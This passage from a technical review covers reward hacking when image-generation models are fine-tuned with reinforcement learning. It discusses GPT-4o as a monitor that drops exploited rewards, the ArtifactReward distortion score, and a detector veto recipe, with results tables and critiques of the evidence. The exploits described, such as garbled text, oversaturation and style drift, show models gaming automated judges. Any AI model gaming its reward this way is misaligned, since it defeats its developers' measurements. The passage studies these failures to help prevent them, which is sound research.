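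However, a model can still reach a target score through an exploit, which may be the easiest way. Ba and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to inspect sample pictures every 100 steps. They gave it examples and descriptions of the damage that each reward typically causes. If it recognized such damage, the training procedure dropped the reward responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

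Training started with four rewards. CLIP predicted human choices correctly 60% of the time, and HPS 73%. ICT, which scores how well an image matches the text, and HP, which scores human preference, were right about 88% of the time. At step 200, GPT-4o detected oversaturation and vertical stripes, so HPS was dropped. At step 600, it detected blurred textures, so CLIP was dropped too. Both failures happened while the prompt-specific targets were in use, so the targets alone did not prevent hacking. From step 800, training continued with ICT and HP, and the targets came from the best images in the current batch instead of the original 50. This allows further improvement but removes the fixed stopping point.

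The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with the original model, prompt by prompt. The weighted sum has the best result on all four rewards.

| Method | ICT and HP both higher | All four rewards higher | All four lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of four rewards | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Average of four single-reward models | 27.0% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
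| PG-OT without the final stage | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

PG-OT's largest lead is on ICT and HP, the two rewards it trained on until the end, so the human study is better evidence. Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred PG-OT to the original model 76% of the time, to the weighted sum 80% of the time and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. HP alone did better against PG-OT than the weighted sum did, which suggests that adding the other three rewards to the sum did more harm than good.

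Much of PG-OT's advantage could therefore come from dropping CLIP and HPS. A plain sum of ICT and HP would test this, but Ba and colleagues did not include one. They report a run without optimal transport, but its figure for ICT and HP is 18.2% in one table and 28.3% in another, with identical figures for all four rewards. ICT and HP come from their own earlier work, as does one of the two datasets they used to measure the rewards' accuracy.

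GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 test images, and using it added only 0.4% to the cost of training. Simple statistics worked less well. One measured how far the scores had shifted, but it jumped for all four rewards at once when hacking began, so it could not identify the one responsible. However, GPT-4o relied on examples from runs that had already collapsed, and a new kind of damage might not match any of them.

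### Asking about distortions directly

Instead of dropping a faulty reward, a developer can add one that covers what the others overlook. ArtifactReward, from Hong and colleagues, puts a question about unrealistic artifacts to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}}$$

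If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the picture scores 0.75.

The vision-language model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. The procedure, called automatic prompt optimization, needs about 200 generated images that people have labelled as clean or distorted:

1. It starts with a simple question, "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"
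2. It puts the question to the vision-language model for every labelled image and collects the wrong answers.
3. A language model looks at samples of these errors, suggests what went wrong and rewrites the question.
4. The procedure scores the old and new questions and keeps the best few for the next round.

The score for a question is the log-likelihood of the correct labels. A correct answer with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 0.11, while one with probability 0.6 lowers it by 0.51. This favors questions that produce confident correct answers, which is useful because the probability is used as the reward.

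Hong and colleagues' supplement gives an example of an optimized question. The question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It does not mention extra limbs or malformed hands, but its general wording about anomalies would cover them.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and distorted images, tied in 2 and scored the distorted image higher in 39. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards. But neither the paper nor its supplement states that the images used to tune the question were separate from these pairs. The question was tuned on about 200 samples, close to the number of test pairs, so the two sets could be the same. Tuning a single question is less prone to overfitting than training a network with billions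 of weights, so any inflation may be modest, but 0.80 is best treated as an upper estimate.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier training setups and to the combination of rewards from Jiang and colleagues' T2I-R1. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE without and with ArtifactReward.

| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic quality, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic quality, 7B |
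|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 combination | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

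Realism rose in all ten cases, and consistency with the prompt rose in nine. The largest gain in realism came with HPSv2 on the 7B model, where training had previously made pictures less realistic than the original model's. Aesthetic ratings fell in seven cases, including all six that had HPSv2 among their rewards. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If so, the lower ratings may not mean the pictures got worse. In the six cases with HPSv2, the ratings were still above the original model's.

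The more natural colours may also explain part of the gain in WISE's broad realism rating. EvalAlign's faithfulness rating, which is closer to the target, also rose in every case. With HPSv2, for example, it rose from 0.757 to 0.930 on the 1B model.

All these benchmarks use automatic judges, mostly vision-language models. Training against one such model could produce pictures whose remaining distortions the others also fail to detect, just as several judges accepted Bhatnagar's best-of-16 images. The gains are large and consistent enough that I think some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody has yet counted the malformed hands and bodies in these pictures by eye.

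### Rules that depend on the prompt

Ban and colleagues' October 2026 recipe for Arena combines most of these ideas. It starts with the preference reward and the checklist of requested content. To discourage additions such as the solid toy horse, they wrote another checklist of 26,213 questions about unwanted content. One question is whether the image is free of prominent objects and decoration that the prompt did not request. The resulting "constraint reward" is again the share of "yes" answers.

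Applying the constraint reward to every prompt can do harm. In one example, it reduced a detailed background to flat white. For a prompt like "cat in red moccasins", the model is expected to invent a setting. Ban and colleagues therefore had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open. They apply the constraint reward only to the strict prompts, such as "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background", which make up about 31% of the training set. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the language model on 89.5% of decisions about whether a prompt was strict.

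The recipe normalizes each of the three rewards separately before adding them, an idea that Ban and colleagues credit to GDPO:

$$z = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Unlike GDPO, the recipe from Ban and colleagues takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the whole batch of 1,152 pictures rather than from the 24 pictures of one prompt. If those 24 pictures have almost the same preference score, their normalized scores $z$ are also almost the same, which avoids the problem of near-ties that Pref-GRPO identified. All the rewards have a weight of 1, so there are no weights to tune. However, Ban and colleagues did not test the recipe without separate normalization, so how much the normalization contributes is unknown.

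### A veto instead of another reward

Training FLUX.2-dev on the three rewards still produced two recurring exploits, garbled text and a drift to photorealism. Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each, both using a vision-language model. The garbled-text detector checks the generated picture alone. The photorealism detector applies only to prompts that ask for a non-photographic style. It compares the generated picture with one that the original model made for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to detect from a single picture, and it makes the comparison in both orders.

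The detectors do not add to the reward. They can only cancel a positive preference score:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. For a flagged picture, a preference score of +1.5 becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. An unflagged picture keeps its score, so avoiding an exploit adds no reward by itself.

The veto still affects the other pictures generated from the same prompt, because training compares each picture's reward with the group's mean. The last two columns show each picture's distance from that mean, leaving out the other rewards.

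| Preference score | Flagged | Score after the veto | Relative to the mean, before | Relative to the mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | Yes | 0 | +0.95 | −0.18 |
| +0.8 | No | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| +0.4 | No | +0.4 | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| −0.5 | Yes | −0.5 | −1.05 | −0.68 |

Without the veto, training would have reinforced the flagged picture at +1.5 most strongly. The veto makes training slightly discourage that picture and reinforce the two clean ones.

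The rule has a gap because a score of zero is the average for the batch, not for the prompt. If all the pictures for a difficult prompt score below the batch average, the veto doesn't change their scores, so a flagged picture at −0.2 still ranks above a clean one at −0.8.

### What each part contributed

Ban and colleagues replaced several parts of the recipe in turn and measured win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev. Each cell shows the win rate with the alternative, then with the recipe's own version.

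| Part of the recipe | Alternative | Arena reward, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reward on strict prompts only | On all prompts | 0.605 → 0.642 | 0.520 → 0.581 | 0.556 → 0.561 | 0.499 → 0.611 |
| Detectors on relevant prompts only | On all prompts | 0.559 → 0.635 | 0.570 → 0.571 | 0.500 → 0.567 | 0.552 → 0.585 |
| Detectors as a veto | As an added reward | 0.526 → 0.635 | 0.419 → 0.571 | 0.473 → 0.567 | 0.411 → 0.585 |

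The veto made the biggest difference. With the detectors as an added reward, three of the four win rates were below 0.5, so the model ended up worse than with no training. Ban and colleagues explain that an added reward gives the model something new to exploit. An image can satisfy both detectors by containing no text and looking less like a photograph, even if it is a poor image.

Normalization may have made this worse. Suppose the detectors flag 5% of a batch, giving clean pictures 1 and flagged ones 0. The standard deviation is 0.22, so normalization gives a clean picture +0.23 and a flagged one −4.36. A single false alarm would outweigh almost any difference in preference. Under the veto, the same false alarm can lower a picture's reward by at most its positive preference score.

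This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that ArtifactReward worked well as an added reward. ArtifactReward gives graded scores for a fault that matters in almost every picture, while photorealism is a fault only for some prompts. The tests also differed, as Hong and colleagues measured mainly realism and consistency, while Ban and colleagues asked which picture was better overall. A veto based on ArtifactReward would be an obvious experiment.

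The full recipe has three stages. Stage 1 trains a model with the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards. Stage 2 trains another model with the same rewards plus the veto. Stage 3 averages the two models' weights.

| Model | Arena reward, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and faithfulness only | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
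| Stage 1 | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Stage 2 | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Stage 3 | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

Adding the faithfulness reward produced most of the improvement over preference-only training. The constraint reward helped further, though not equally in every column. The veto did not raise the overall win rate. With the Arena reward, Gemini's figure fell from 0.642 to 0.635, well within the margin of error.

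The detectors may still have worked, because the two exploits may be too rare to affect many comparisons. Clean text accounted for 9% of Stage 2's wins, against 3% of Stage 1's, so the text detector probably had some effect. The most direct test would be to compare how often garbled text or unwanted photorealism appeared before and after the veto, but Ban and colleagues do not report those rates.

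The detectors also cover only exploits that someone has already noticed. Ban and colleagues found theirs by inspecting failures of the Stage 1 model. Training against the same preference reward may produce other exploits, but the paper does not describe a similar inspection of the Stage 2 model. The Arena reward model, the checklist judge and the detectors also all use the same vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, so an exploit that it fails to detect could get past all of them.

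### Averaging two trained models

Stage 3 needs no further training. It adds half of the weight changes from each of the Stage 1 and Stage 2 runs to the original weights. The Stage 1 and Stage 2 models failed mostly on different prompts. Of the 1,000 test prompts, Stage 1 clearly lost to the original model on 204 and Stage 2 on 234, with 92 prompts in common.

Averaging two checkpoints from the Stage 2 run gave a win rate of 0.644 with the Arena reward and 0.561 with PickScore, below the 0.660 and 0.626 from averaging the two stages. This suggests that the gain came partly from the different rewards, not merely from smoothing out one noisy run. Averaging worked less well in Ba and colleagues' experiments, where the average of four single-reward models did slightly worse than the best weighted sum. Some of those four models had been trained on weak rewards, while both of Ban and colleagues'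 models were already good. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) trains a separate set of weight changes for each reward, merges them, and repeats the process from the merged model.

Half of the final weight changes come from a model trained without the veto, so this step may also bring back some of that model's exploits.

As in the preference-only experiments, each figure is for the best of five checkpoints from a single training run. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. The gap between 0.642 and 0.660 could therefore be due to chance, but the advantage of the veto over an added reward is much larger and appears with both preference rewards and both judges.

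The 791 public prompts are a fairer test because they were not used to choose checkpoints. On these prompts, Stages 1 and 2 both had a win rate of 0.563, and Stage 3 had 0.601. Using the detectors as an added reward gave a win rate of 0.467. The methods ranked in much the same order as on the prompts used to choose checkpoints, but the gains were smaller.

### More votes and live ratings

To find out how much the preference data mattered, Ban and colleagues repeated Stage 1 with versions of their reward model trained on fewer votes.

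| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate, Gemini |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 0.642 |

More votes helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added seven points, and a further 56-fold increase added only 3.5. More votes also did not make up for dropping the other rewards. Trained on all the votes, the Arena reward model alone scored 0.507, lower than the 10,000-vote version combined with the two checklists.

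The number of training prompts seems to matter less than their quality. Stage 3 still reached 0.615 with PickScore and 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000. Stage 1 did 3.6 points worse with 100,000 unfiltered prompts than with the 10,000 filtered ones.

Unlike most of the studies covered here, this one also has large-scale human ratings, because Ban and colleagues entered their models on Arena's live leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1133 to 1190 after Stage 1 and to 1202 after Stage 3. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons against the original model, which is between GPT-5.4's 57% and Gemini's 66%.

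Stage 1 and Stage 3 differ by only 12 points, and the Stage 3 rating alone has a margin of error of 13. The votes therefore confirm that the trained models are better than the original, but not that the veto and the averaging improved them further.

Ideogram-4 gained less. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1224 after Stage 1, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, whereas preference-only training had badly damaged the model. The constraint reward seems to have been decisive, since adding it to the Arena reward raised the win rate from 0.401 to 0.553.

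Arena trained its reward model on votes from the same leaderboard, so the ratings measure success with the voters whose preferences the reward model had learned. The new votes are human judgments, so they would penalize any exploit that voters dislike, but they would not reveal one that voters overlook.
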